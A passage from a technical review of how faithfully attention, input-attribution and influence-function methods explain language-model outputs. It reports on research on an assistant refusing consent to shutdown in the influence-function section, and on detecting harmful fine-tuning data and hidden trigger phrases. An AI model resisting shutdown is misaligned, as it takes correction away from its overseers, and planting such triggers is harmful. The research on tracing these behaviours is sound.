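As *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out, most of this debate concerned recurrent classifiers with a single attention mechanism. Current language models are transformers, which have many attention mechanisms, called heads, in every layer. When a head processes token $i$, its weight on an earlier token $j$ is

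$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is a score for how well the two tokens match. The head then adds up a list of numbers from each token, called its value vector, multiplied by these weights. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers of 24 heads, so it calculates 672 weights for each pair of tokens. Anyone who wants a single heat map has to average them or choose among them.

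Even a single head's weights can mislead. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes less than a weight of 0.1 on one of length 2. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists an adjustment for vector length among several proposed improvements to attention-based explanations. Information also moves between positions from layer to layer, so by the middle of the network the activations at a period may contain information about the whole sentence. A high weight on the period could then mean that the sentence mattered.

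Attention sinks are a further complication. These tokens draw a lot of attention but carry little content, such as the marker at the start of a text. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the first token gets the most attention in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models. A common explanation is that a head's weights have to add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, so the model learns to put the surplus on a token where it has little effect.

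Sinks can easily distort an average. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) measured how attention declines with distance. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, attention to tokens 80 places back was about 90% lower than to tokens 5 places back. At 100 places, it appeared to be more than three times as high as at 5, because the sampling method had picked up the first token.

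Discarding the sinks may remove useful information. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) used attention to find the passages in a long prompt that caused a particular answer. Within a passage, attention concentrated on a few tokens, often periods, and averaging only the highest weights worked better than averaging all of them. They suspect that the model collects information about a sentence at these tokens.

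### Whether behavior follows attention

Two small studies found that attention to a piece of text did not predict its effect. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined prompts that told a language model not to use a certain word. On the hardest prompts, average attention to that word within the instruction was 0.011 when the model used it and 0.012 when the model avoided it. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of text inserted into a model's context. The kind that received the most attention had no effect on behavior, and the only kind that did ranked third for attention. Both studies averaged over heads, which could have hidden a few heads whose attention did matter.

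Dangal and Shakya changed the attention directly in four base models (GPT-2, OPT-1.3B, and Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters). They hypothesized that articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model keep track of earlier text, so they added a constant to the score $s_{ij}$ of every such token, in all heads and layers. The largest constant, 2, multiplies the token's weight relative to tokens of other kinds by about 7.4. The measured attention to these tokens rose by only 16% to 24%.

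Raising attention mostly did not improve the models' behavior. GPT-2 and the smaller Llama showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT-1.3B did slightly better at short distances and slightly worse at long ones, which nearly canceled out. The larger Llama got worse, but that result comes from only two runs. The shift in attention was confirmed only for tokens five places back, although much of the tested behavior involved longer distances. The experiment is therefore good evidence that raising attention everywhere at once doesn't help, but weaker evidence that attention has no causal role.

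Adding new punctuation made a difference. Inserting commas at likely clause boundaries in GPT-2's input lowered the probability of a target word 80 tokens later by 0.007, compared with 0.029 for inserting random content words. The study's proposed explanation is that a new comma gives the model another position to store information in, whereas extra attention only makes it read more from positions whose content is already fixed. But the random words were also inserted at random places, so position may explain part of the difference.

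One of Dangal and Shakya's arguments does not work. In a test of recalling a name from earlier text, OPT-1.3B scored 84.0% at the longest distance and the smaller Llama scored 58.5%. They say this is the opposite of what attention would lead us to expect. But OPT's attention also declined less with distance, so the comparison fits the view that attention matters. A better argument is that both models recalled the name more often at longer distances even though their attention fell. However, the longer distances also changed the spacing between the competing facts.

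### Learning which heads to use

If some heads are informative and others are mostly noise, a weighted combination could work where a plain average fails. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give each head a coefficient and score a piece of text $s$ by

$$\mathrm{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

Here $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ places on $s$, averaged over the tokens of the generated sentence, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is that head's coefficient. The method, AT2, learns the coefficients by removing random halves of the input and recording how the probability of the model's original sentence changes. Training uses 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, which requires about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, explaining a new answer requires no removals.

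In one example, a model answered a question about a football kicker's shortest field goal. One head attended strongly to "27", "21" and "25", the distances of his three kicks, while two others attended to unrelated parts of the report. Plain averaging across heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, but AT2 identified the relevant tokens.

The researchers tested instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on summarization and question answering. They also tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scoring parts of its reasoning trace as well as the prompt. The baselines were averaged attention, gradients, and a LIME-like method that used 32 to 256 new removals for each answer. The researchers measured how much the answer's probability fell when the five highest-scoring pieces of text were removed, and how well the scores predicted the effects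 of random removals.

AT2 consistently beat gradients and averaged attention on both measures, and it matched the LIME-like method when that method used a substantial number of removals. AT2 was more than twice as fast as a single run of the model. Averaged attention did poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. Earlier work by Cohen-Wang and others had found averaged attention nearly as good as the LIME-like method for some models and very inaccurate for others, so a user can't trust it on a new model without checking.

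AT2's success shows that attention contains enough information to predict the effect of removing text, which is a narrower claim than saying that attention explains the answer. The test also somewhat favors attention, because the researchers removed text by blocking all attention to it. They acknowledge that the method ignores interactions between pieces of text. Attention also contributes to the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so a word that mattered only for "dog" may get credit when the model writes "cat".

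It is less clear how well the coefficients transfer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that coefficients learned from a general dataset worked about as well as those learned for the specific task. But when Wang and colleagues used AT2 to trace planted text, it beat averaged attention on three datasets and did worse on three others. They suggest that the heads that matter may vary by task.

Other ways of selecting attention weights also look promising. *RCStat* (2025) ranks heads by a statistic that needs no labeled examples. Using only the highest-ranked heads improved source attribution by 2% to 3% over using all of them. Using only the lowest-ranked heads reduced accuracy on one dataset to 2.8%, close to random. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scores tokens by whether they consistently receive the strongest attention across layers. The paper reports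 faithfulness comparable to more complex methods, with 30% less delay.

### Verdicts

The finding that raw attention weights are not a reliable explanation **holds**. Averaged attention fails badly on some instruction-tuned models, and it did worse than AT2 on the one reasoning model Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested. The evidence from base models, which covers models up to about 3 billion parameters, is weaker because it comes mainly from one intervention study with few runs on the Llama models.

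The finding **fails** for attention weighted by a learned model if an explanation only has to predict the effect of removing text. This verdict covers two instruction-tuned models and one reasoning model, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer. It may not extend to tasks unlike those used to learn the coefficients.

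## Deleting the words an explanation marks as important

Most studies of faithfulness delete the words that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did with AT2. The test is popular because researchers can run it without knowing how the model works.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text models, gave the test its two standard measures. Let $m(x)$ be the probability of the predicted label for the full text $x$, and let $r$ be the words that the explanation selects:

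$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the selected words are deleted, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop when only the selected words remain, so a value near zero is good.

Suppose a classifier gives "The acting was not good and I dozed off" a 0.9 probability of being negative. Three explanations might score as follows:

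| Selected words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dozed off" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| "not good", "dozed off" | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| "acting", "and" | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

"Dozed off" is almost enough for the classification by itself, but deleting it changes little because "not good" still supports the same classification. Low comprehensiveness therefore does not prove that the model did not use the selected words.

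The scores also depend on what the model outputs when given no text. If the classifier returned 0.85 for an empty review, almost any selection of words would look sufficient. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) proposed versions of both measures that adjust for this baseline.

A more serious problem is that "The acting was and I" is not a sentence anyone would write. When the probability falls, it may be because the deleted words mattered or because the remaining text is strange.

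### Retraining after each deletion

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate these two causes for images. They replaced the pixels that a method ranked highest with a fixed value throughout the dataset, then trained a new network on the altered images. Because the new network was trained on images with these replacements, any loss of accuracy should come from the missing information. They trained five networks for every combination of method and amount of deletion.

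The datasets were ImageNet, Food 101 and Birdsnap, which contain photographs of everyday objects, dishes and birds, respectively. On ImageNet, a network retrained with 90% of the pixels deleted at random still reached 63.5% accuracy, compared with 76.7% on intact pictures. Photographs are evidently very redundant. If accuracy collapses when pixels are deleted without retraining, this may be mostly because the network was not trained on such images.

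Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random deletion. Neither did SmoothGrad, although it takes much more computation. The only methods that beat random deletion were SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of SmoothGrad's noisy gradients, and VarGrad, which uses their variance.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) later reported similar results for two of these methods. When the researchers deleted the pixels that Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation or DeepSHAP marked as important, accuracy on small photographs did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. GradCAM did much better, which may be because its maps are smooth. When the researchers smoothed the maps of one of their own methods, that method caught up with GradCAM.

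*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) points out that blurring a map uses neither the model nor the data, so it cannot add information about how the model works, yet such processing often improved the score. A retrained network can probably guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbors, but not a solid patch. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) cites several studies that object to filling the holes with a fixed value, since a network may still recognize a bird from a bird-shaped hole.

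Retraining also changes the model the explanation described. If the researchers delete a feature that the original network relied on, the new network can learn to use another that carries the same information. Accuracy then stays the same, and a correct explanation gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when features are fully redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. Their results are strong evidence that the highlighted pixels were not necessary for the task, but weaker evidence that the original networks did not use them.

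### Why prompts with holes are harder to handle

Deleting words is less of a problem for models like BERT, which are trained to fill in masked words and whose training therefore includes millions of texts with gaps. Generative models are usually trained on complete text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh argue that such a model's output on a prompt with missing words may show only how well it handles damaged text.

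Retraining is hardly a practical remedy. Testing seven methods at five levels of deletion, with five training runs each, would take 175 runs, and each run could involve billions of parameters. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh mention a proposal by Vafa and colleagues (2021) that takes less computation, which is to fine-tune a model on partly erased inputs. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) collects a chatbot's answers to prompts with sentences removed, but uses them to fine-tune a small substitute model, not the chatbot. Neither approach trains a new language model for every method and level of deletion, as Hooker and colleagues did with image classifiers.

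A generative model can also answer from memory. If a prompt includes the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" and then asks for the capital of France, deleting the sentence will not change the answer. The model may still have read the answer from the prompt when the sentence was there.

### Filling the holes with natural text

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh use a second language model, the editor, to rewrite the important words instead of deleting them. An attribution method ranks the words by how much they made the model being explained prefer its chosen label to the runner-up. The researchers mask the top 10%, and the editor fills the gaps with text that should produce the runner-up label. If the label does not change, they mask another 10%, stopping at 50%. The best attribution method is the one that needs the least masking to change the label.

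The experiments used two versions of Gemma-2b, a language model with 2 billion parameters. One was fine-tuned for each classification task and the other was the ordinary instruction-tuned version. An altered text counted as abnormal if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original texts.

For the instruction-tuned model, simply deleting words made 20% of texts abnormal when a gradient method chose the words and 81% when KernelSHAP chose them. An ordinary deletion test would therefore have compared the two methods unfairly. Replacing words with a mask symbol made over 90% of texts abnormal, while the editors made 1% to 11% abnormal.

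The fine-tuned model classified almost no texts as abnormal, however the researchers altered them. This may mean that it tolerates damaged text, or that fine-tuning made it worse at recognizing normal English.

The table shows the average percentage of words masked across three editors. Lower is better, and texts whose label never changed count as 50%.

| Method | Film-review sentences, fine-tuned | Film-review sentences, instruction-tuned | News topics, instruction-tuned |
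|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 33.5 | 41.2 | 44.5 |
| Deleting one token | 35.2 | 41.1 | 43.3 |
| Gradient × input | 41.0 | 43.2 | 43.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.1 | 44.7 | 43.2 |
| KernelSHAP | 45.0 | 43.7 | 42.9 |
| Random order | 45.0 | 44.6 | 43.1 |

On the fine-tuned model, the simplest methods were clearly better than random order, while Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP were not. On the instruction-tuned model, the advantage of the simplest methods shrank to about 3 points for film-review sentences and disappeared for news. All the methods beat random order by 2 to 4 points on full-length film reviews.

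Integrated Gradients was at a disadvantage in this comparison because the researchers used only five steps along its path, far fewer than its inventors recommended. The test also depends on the editor, which is given the target label and may be able to change the classification by writing "terrible" into almost any gap. This probably explains why random order did as well as it did.

### Deleting words in proportion to their scores

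Another repair avoids choosing a fixed set of words. An existing soft version of the test treats each word's score as the probability of keeping the word, blanks out the embeddings of the rest, and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that this test favors methods with generally high scores, because keeping more words makes them look better at preserving the output.

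In their example from film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while Integrated Gradients kept 18. The random scores also got a better sufficiency result, 0.132 compared with 0.089. (In this version of the measure, higher is better.)

Their correction raises every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average over the $m$ words equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

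If two words have scores of 0.81 and 0.09, the test keeps 45% of the words on average. To keep 60%, it sets the exponent $\alpha$ to 0.5, which changes the scores to 0.9 and 0.3. The words' ranking by score stays the same, and every method keeps the same amount of text.

Huang and Chan tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three classification tasks and two writing tasks. With the correction, every method had better average sufficiency than random scores. But on Mistral, the methods' average comprehensiveness was between 0.490 and 0.520, close to the 0.499 for random scores.

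Huang and Chan's method, Grad-ELLM, had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models. On Llama, however, this result depends on one dataset of yes-or-no questions, where scores ranged from about 1.6 to 2.4, compared with less than 0.82 on every other dataset. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM drops to fourth place, and raw attention rises from below random to second.

Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the words. This is a problem because people who read an explanation usually look at only the few highest-ranked words. Huang and Chan say it is unclear whether the methods rank those words badly or the model needs more context to do the task. They also acknowledge that blanked-out embeddings are still unnatural inputs.

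### Training the model to accept gaps

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, change the model instead of the test. Their Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by restoring text in which a mask symbol has replaced anywhere from none to all of the tokens. Because the mask symbol comes to mean "no information here", they use it as the baseline for Integrated Gradients, replacing the all-zero embedding that an ordinary language model never sees in training. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

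The idea deals with the problem of unnatural inputs, but Madsen and colleagues' definition of faithfulness also requires the scores to predict what happens when someone changes the input. Integrated Gradients uses blends of the mask symbol and the real token, but training includes only the unblended versions. A model trained to restore missing words is also especially good at guessing them from the rest of the text, so deleting one of several clues may still have little effect. The idea doesn't help with assistants that companies have already trained in the usual way.

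### When the model already knows the answer

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied the effect of memory directly. They wrote prompts for 1,987 multiple-choice questions about computer security, each with six relevant passages. Three passages came from documents they used to fine-tune each model, and three from documents they left out. They compared how four attribution methods ranked the passages before and after fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, Qwen 3 8B and Qwen 3 32B.

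The rankings changed a lot. Agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most. Fine-tuning can change more than a model's knowledge, so new knowledge may not explain all of the change in rankings. Three of the methods calculate scores from the probability of the answer, and their scores generally fell after fine-tuning. The fourth uses the model's internal activations, and its scores hardly changed.

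Trinh and colleagues also used the scores to guess which passages the model had already learned. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% by chance. None of the methods was designed for this, but the result shows that a user can't tell from a low score whether a passage was irrelevant or already familiar to the model.

The scores may not be wrong. If a model no longer needs a passage, a low score correctly describes how little the model depends on it. Trinh and colleagues distinguish between the effect of a passage's text and the usefulness of the knowledge in it, and the methods measure only the effect. That is reasonable for debugging a model, but it would mislead a system that uses the scores to choose citations, because the system could discard the passage a reader needs to check the answer.

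Redundant evidence causes the same problem here as in the film-review example. With only the three passages that one method, TracLLM, ranked highest, Qwen 3 32B gained as much accuracy as it did with all six. Removing those three reduced the gain by only 44%, because the other passages contained much of the same information.

The study also found that deletion tests favor attribution methods that work by deletion. If a method scores a passage by removing it and recording the fall in the answer's probability, a test that does the same will rate the method highly. When Trinh and colleagues instead measured correct answers and stable rankings, a different method came first on both Qwen models.

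### Hiding the answer in a long prompt

Researchers can avoid much of this by planting the evidence themselves. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, hid a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long, irrelevant essay and asked the model for the password. Because the password was invented, the model could not have known it already. They used only prompts that the model answered correctly, and measured how much of each method's total score fell on the relevant text, which they defined as the hidden sentence, the question and the standing instructions.

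They tested seven existing methods on Llama 2 7B, and six of them also on an instruction-tuned 7B Mistral model and a 14B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For some of the methods, the table gives the percentage of the score that fell on relevant text. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values, and ABO is Zhang and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Mistral, 1,000 tokens | Mistral, 10,000 tokens | Reasoning model, 1,000 tokens | Reasoning model, 10,000 tokens |
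|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.2 | 0.7 | 8.2 | 0.8 |
| Size of the gradient | 10.2 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.4 |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5 | 3.7 | 16.7 | 3.8 |
| AT2 | 20.4 | 5.6 | 21.8 | 5.0 |
| ABO | 45.3 | 15.4 | 38.9 | 15.4 |

AT2, the best existing method, put about 80% of its score on irrelevant text at 1,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens, every existing method put at least 94% of its score there. On Llama 2, the share of AT2's score on relevant text fell from 21% at 1,000 tokens to 7% at 4,000. Common words like "the" and "of" and the breaks between sentences received much of the score.

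Part of this decline occurs because longer prompts contain more irrelevant text. Suppose a method gives each of 75 relevant tokens a score of 1 and every other token a score of 0.01. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, 89% of the total score falls on relevant text. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, only 43% does, although the method separates the two kinds of token equally well. On the longer prompts, AT2 scored about 6 to 8 times as high as a baseline that gives every token the same score, compared with about 3 times on the shorter ones. Someone who reads only the ten highest-scoring words might still find the password.

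The same point applies to ABO's lead. ABO adds an adjustable amount to the attention each token receives and searches for the adjustments that make the answer most probable. It also penalizes large adjustments on many tokens at once. This pushes its scores towards a few tokens, and methods with such concentrated scores do better on the test.

A separate experiment suggests that the existing methods rank tokens better than these percentages imply. Zhang and colleagues deleted the lowest-ranked 90% of the tokens in long question-answering prompts. Qwen 3 14B then answered 56% of the questions correctly with AT2's ranking and 41% with gradients, compared with 4% when all tokens had the same score. When they deleted only 10%, accuracy was about 80% with both AT2 and gradients.

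This seems to contradict Huang and Chan, who found little advantage over random scores when the test kept few words. The results probably differ because the model can do without a lot of the text in a long prompt but very little of the text in a short review.

### Did the answer come from the prompt?

In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) planted false facts instead of passwords. One passage said that Newport County, a Welsh football club, had its headquarters in Ankara. The answer "Ankara" must have come from the passage, and "Newport" from the model's memory. Other prompts contained two passages with different false answers. The five models were GPT-2 XL and versions of Pythia and Qwen 2.5. None was instruction-tuned or had more than 7 billion parameters.

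The researchers measured how much a method's five highest scores reduced the uncertainty about where the answer came from. With one false passage, deleting single tokens removed about 20% of the uncertainty in a typical case. Integrated Gradients and attention from a single head removed only about 9%.

Integrated Gradients was much better at locating the answer word itself, usually ranking it among the top few tokens. So it could often highlight "Ankara" in the passage without showing whether the model had relied on the passage, which is what a user needs to know when checking if an answer comes from a supplied document.

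A new method, MechLight, did best overall. It finds the attention head that most favors the model's answer over the alternative and shows what that head attended to. But to choose the head, MechLight needs both the answer in the passage and the answer in the model's memory as input. Anyone who has both can tell which source the model used by reading its answer, so the comparison is rather favorable to MechLight.

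All four methods got worse as the passages grew longer. With two long passages, deletion and Integrated Gradients tended to favor the later one, and the two attention methods favored the earlier one. This pattern remained when the researchers swapped the passages. Since the two groups of methods favored opposite positions on the same models, the models' own sensitivity to position can explain at most part of the pattern.

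Sun and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether methods that pass deletion tests also do well when the right answer is known. They were surprised that Integrated Gradients and attention did so poorly in that setting after scoring high on faithfulness tests, but they also suggest that the more faithful methods were more useful.

### Verdicts

The finding that many attribution methods identify important inputs no better than chance **holds in changed form**. On instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, several popular methods were close to random on some short texts. On long prompts they clearly beat chance but still gave most of the credit to irrelevant text, including on the one reasoning model Zhang and colleagues tested. In base models, Integrated Gradients and attention were poor indicators of whether an answer came from the prompt. All of this evidence is analogous, because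 the studies used rewriting, soft deletion or planted facts instead of retraining the model after each deletion.

Deletion tests confuse a word's importance with the damage done by removing it. This finding **holds** for instruction-tuned models, though the direct measurements come from a single model with 2 billion parameters. A generative model can also give the same answer from memory after the evidence is deleted, which further confounds the tests. Image classifiers did not have this problem in the same form.

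## Tracing an output back to training examples

Influence functions score a model's training examples, whereas attribution methods score the parts of its input. An example's score estimates how an output would change if that example had counted slightly more during training. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer, its developer might use influence functions to look for the training documents that led to it. The method comes from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017.

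### How the estimate works

The direct way to measure an example's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the outputs, which takes a training run for every example. An influence function replaces those runs with a calculation on the finished model:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ holds the model's weights, $f$ is the output to explain, such as the log-probability of an answer, and $L(z,\theta)$ is the loss, or prediction error, on training example $z$. The negative gradient $-\nabla L$ is the direction in which an extra copy of $z$ would push the weights. The Hessian $H$ describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the current weights. Its inverse shrinks the push in directions that would quickly worsen predictions on other examples and enlarges it in directions that would hardly affect them. The gradient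 $\nabla f$ converts the movement of the weights into a change in the output. With $N$ training examples, adding a copy of $z$ changes $f$ by about $\mathcal{I}(z)/N$, and removing $z$ changes it by about $-\mathcal{I}(z)/N$.

Suppose a model has a single weight and always predicts the average of its training data, which are 1, 2, 3 and 6, so it predicts 3. With half the squared error as the loss, the Hessian is 1 and the influence of the 6 is 3. Dividing by the four examples, removing the 6 should lower the prediction by 3/4, to 2.25. The actual prediction without it is 2. The estimate is off because it assumes that the effect of removing an example is proportional to the effect of slightly reducing its weight. With 1,000 numbers, the estimated and actual changes would differ by only 0.1%.

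Influence is harder to compute for neural networks. Their loss has many minima, training usually stops before reaching one, and $H$ may have no inverse. Researchers therefore add a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of $H$ (damping). They also have to approximate $H$, since for a model with a billion weights it has $10^{18}$ entries. Because $\nabla f$ depends on the input, invisible changes to a picture can alter influence rankings as well as saliency maps, as Ghorbani and colleagues showed.

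### Estimates and retraining in image classifiers

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) removed one training example at a time, continued training from the finished weights for a small share of the original steps, and recorded the change in loss on a test input. They then correlated these changes with the influence-function estimates. Retraining from scratch takes far more computation, and it gave similar correlations in a check.

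Their smallest network, which classified iris flowers, was small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. The rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, and the loss surface curved more sharply in deeper networks, which makes a straight-line estimate less accurate.

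For larger networks, they retrained without each of the 40 examples with the highest estimated influence. The table gives rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss, ordered by network depth. MNIST contains handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
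| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, the match gets worse in deeper networks on both datasets. Weight decay also made the match worse for two of the four networks on CIFAR-10, so it does not always help. Each figure comes from a single test image, and the choice of image affected the result. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.09 with a test image that had a typical loss.

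On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. Training the original network for two more passes over the data, with nothing removed, changed the loss on one of those test images by 0.679. Extra training could therefore hide the effect of removing a single training image, so the low correlations may be partly due to the retraining.

### What the estimates approximate

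Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch into five parts. Three of them explained most of it:

- Retraining from scratch can lead to a different solution from the one the network had reached.
- Damping keeps the estimated weights close to the old ones.
- Retraining continues to improve a network that had not finished learning.

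The other two parts, the straight-line approximation and the error in inverting the Hessian, were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

They concluded that influence functions approximate a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function. For the removal of $z$, it is the result of minimizing

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta,\theta^s) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$$

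where $\theta^s$ holds the trained weights and $D_i$ measures how far the prediction on example $i$ has moved from the trained model's. The second term raises the loss on $z$, and the third keeps the weights close to $\theta^s$. The result is a model that has partly unlearned $z$ and otherwise changed as little as possible.

For a small digit classifier, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.01 with retraining from scratch, 0.35 with retraining from the trained weights, and 0.99 with the new quantity. For ResNet-20, the correlations were −0.06, 0.09 and 0.76, in the same order. For each network, they are based on only 20 randomly chosen removals. The same three parts also explained most of the mismatch in a two-layer language model. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they found no strong relationship with depth.

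Bae and colleagues therefore reject the word "fragile". Their defense seems right for finding mislabeled examples, which requires only a useful ranking. But it does not help a publisher who wants to know whether a model would have produced a passage without the publisher's articles. Finding that out requires retraining the model without them, and Bae and colleagues' own figures show that the estimates can be poor predictions of the result.

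### The first large language models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to use the method at scale, on four pretrained models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Earlier work had stopped at 300 million. They used EK-FAC to approximate the Hessian separately for each layer, and searched at least 10 million training sequences in most of their experiments.

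One of their queries was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential sequences shared phrases with the answer, such as a news report that a government had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay. Influence was also spread across many sequences. In the eight queries whose distributions they plotted for the largest model, no single sequence would have multiplied the answer's probability by more than about 2.7, and most had far less effect.

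These examples are plausible, but there is limited evidence that they are faithful. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against a quantity defined by Bae and colleagues, not against retraining, and the largest language model in that check had 810 million parameters. They also treated sequences as spurious if their influence came from only a few tokens, and usually left them out of the examples, although they did not know whether these sequences were errors. Many of the answers came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, so the study concerns how a pretrained model became able to produce such answers, not why the assistant gave them.

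Their most surprising result was that a training sequence had almost no influence if its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the query. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (Matelsky, Ungar and Kording, 2024) measured influence directly by fine-tuning Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, on one sentence at a time. After training on "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C", the model was equally likely to produce "A is bigger than C" and its reverse. The two results are hard to compare because Matelsky and colleagues scored whole sentences, and training on any sentence with an invented name makes that name more likely wherever it appears.

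### Negative results on instruction-tuned models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on small datasets where they believed they knew which examples were influential. In one task, the methods had to find 20 harmful examples that had undone a model's safety training, mixed in with harmless ones. In another, the examples to find were in the same category as the query, such as the same emotion. In a third, they contained the same hidden trigger phrase as the query.

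The researchers tested three versions of influence functions, one of which ignored the Hessian. The baseline, representation similarity, finds training examples that produce similar internal activations. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the top-ranked example was of the expected kind.

| Task | Llama 2, best influence method | Llama 2, similarity | Mistral, best influence method | Mistral, similarity |
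|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of data | 95.0 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 100 |
| Harmful examples, 8% of data | 7.3 | 97.7 | 21.2 | 96.0 |
| Emotions | 33.2 | 88.5 | 43.8 | 92.2 |
| Sentence transformations | 39.0 | 100 | 54.1 | 100 |
| Arithmetic | 99.0 | 100 | 96.0 | 100 |
| One trigger phrase | 73.0 | 100 | 82.0 | 100 |
| Five trigger phrases | 42.6 | 100 | 20.0 | 95.7 |

When 8% of the training data was harmful, the best influence method on Llama 2 identified the harmful examples no better than chance. In one case, the model gave a harmful answer to a question about insider trading. One influence method traced the answer to an example about recycling paper, while representation similarity traced it to instructions for identity theft.

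Li, Zhao and colleagues give three causes. The first is approximation error. They argue that damping makes the inverse Hessian of a fine-tuned model almost the same in every direction, so it adds little to a comparison of gradients. The second is that nobody can be sure when fine-tuning has converged, and the rankings were unstable during training. The third, which they consider the most fundamental, is that influence functions measure changes in weights, which may not match changes in behavior. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning both moved Llama 2's weights by 0.13, but only the harmful data made it comply with harmful requests.

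The third argument is weak. The formula includes $\nabla f$, so it accounts for the direction of a change as well as its size. The two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart, about the distance we would expect if their weights had moved in perpendicular directions.

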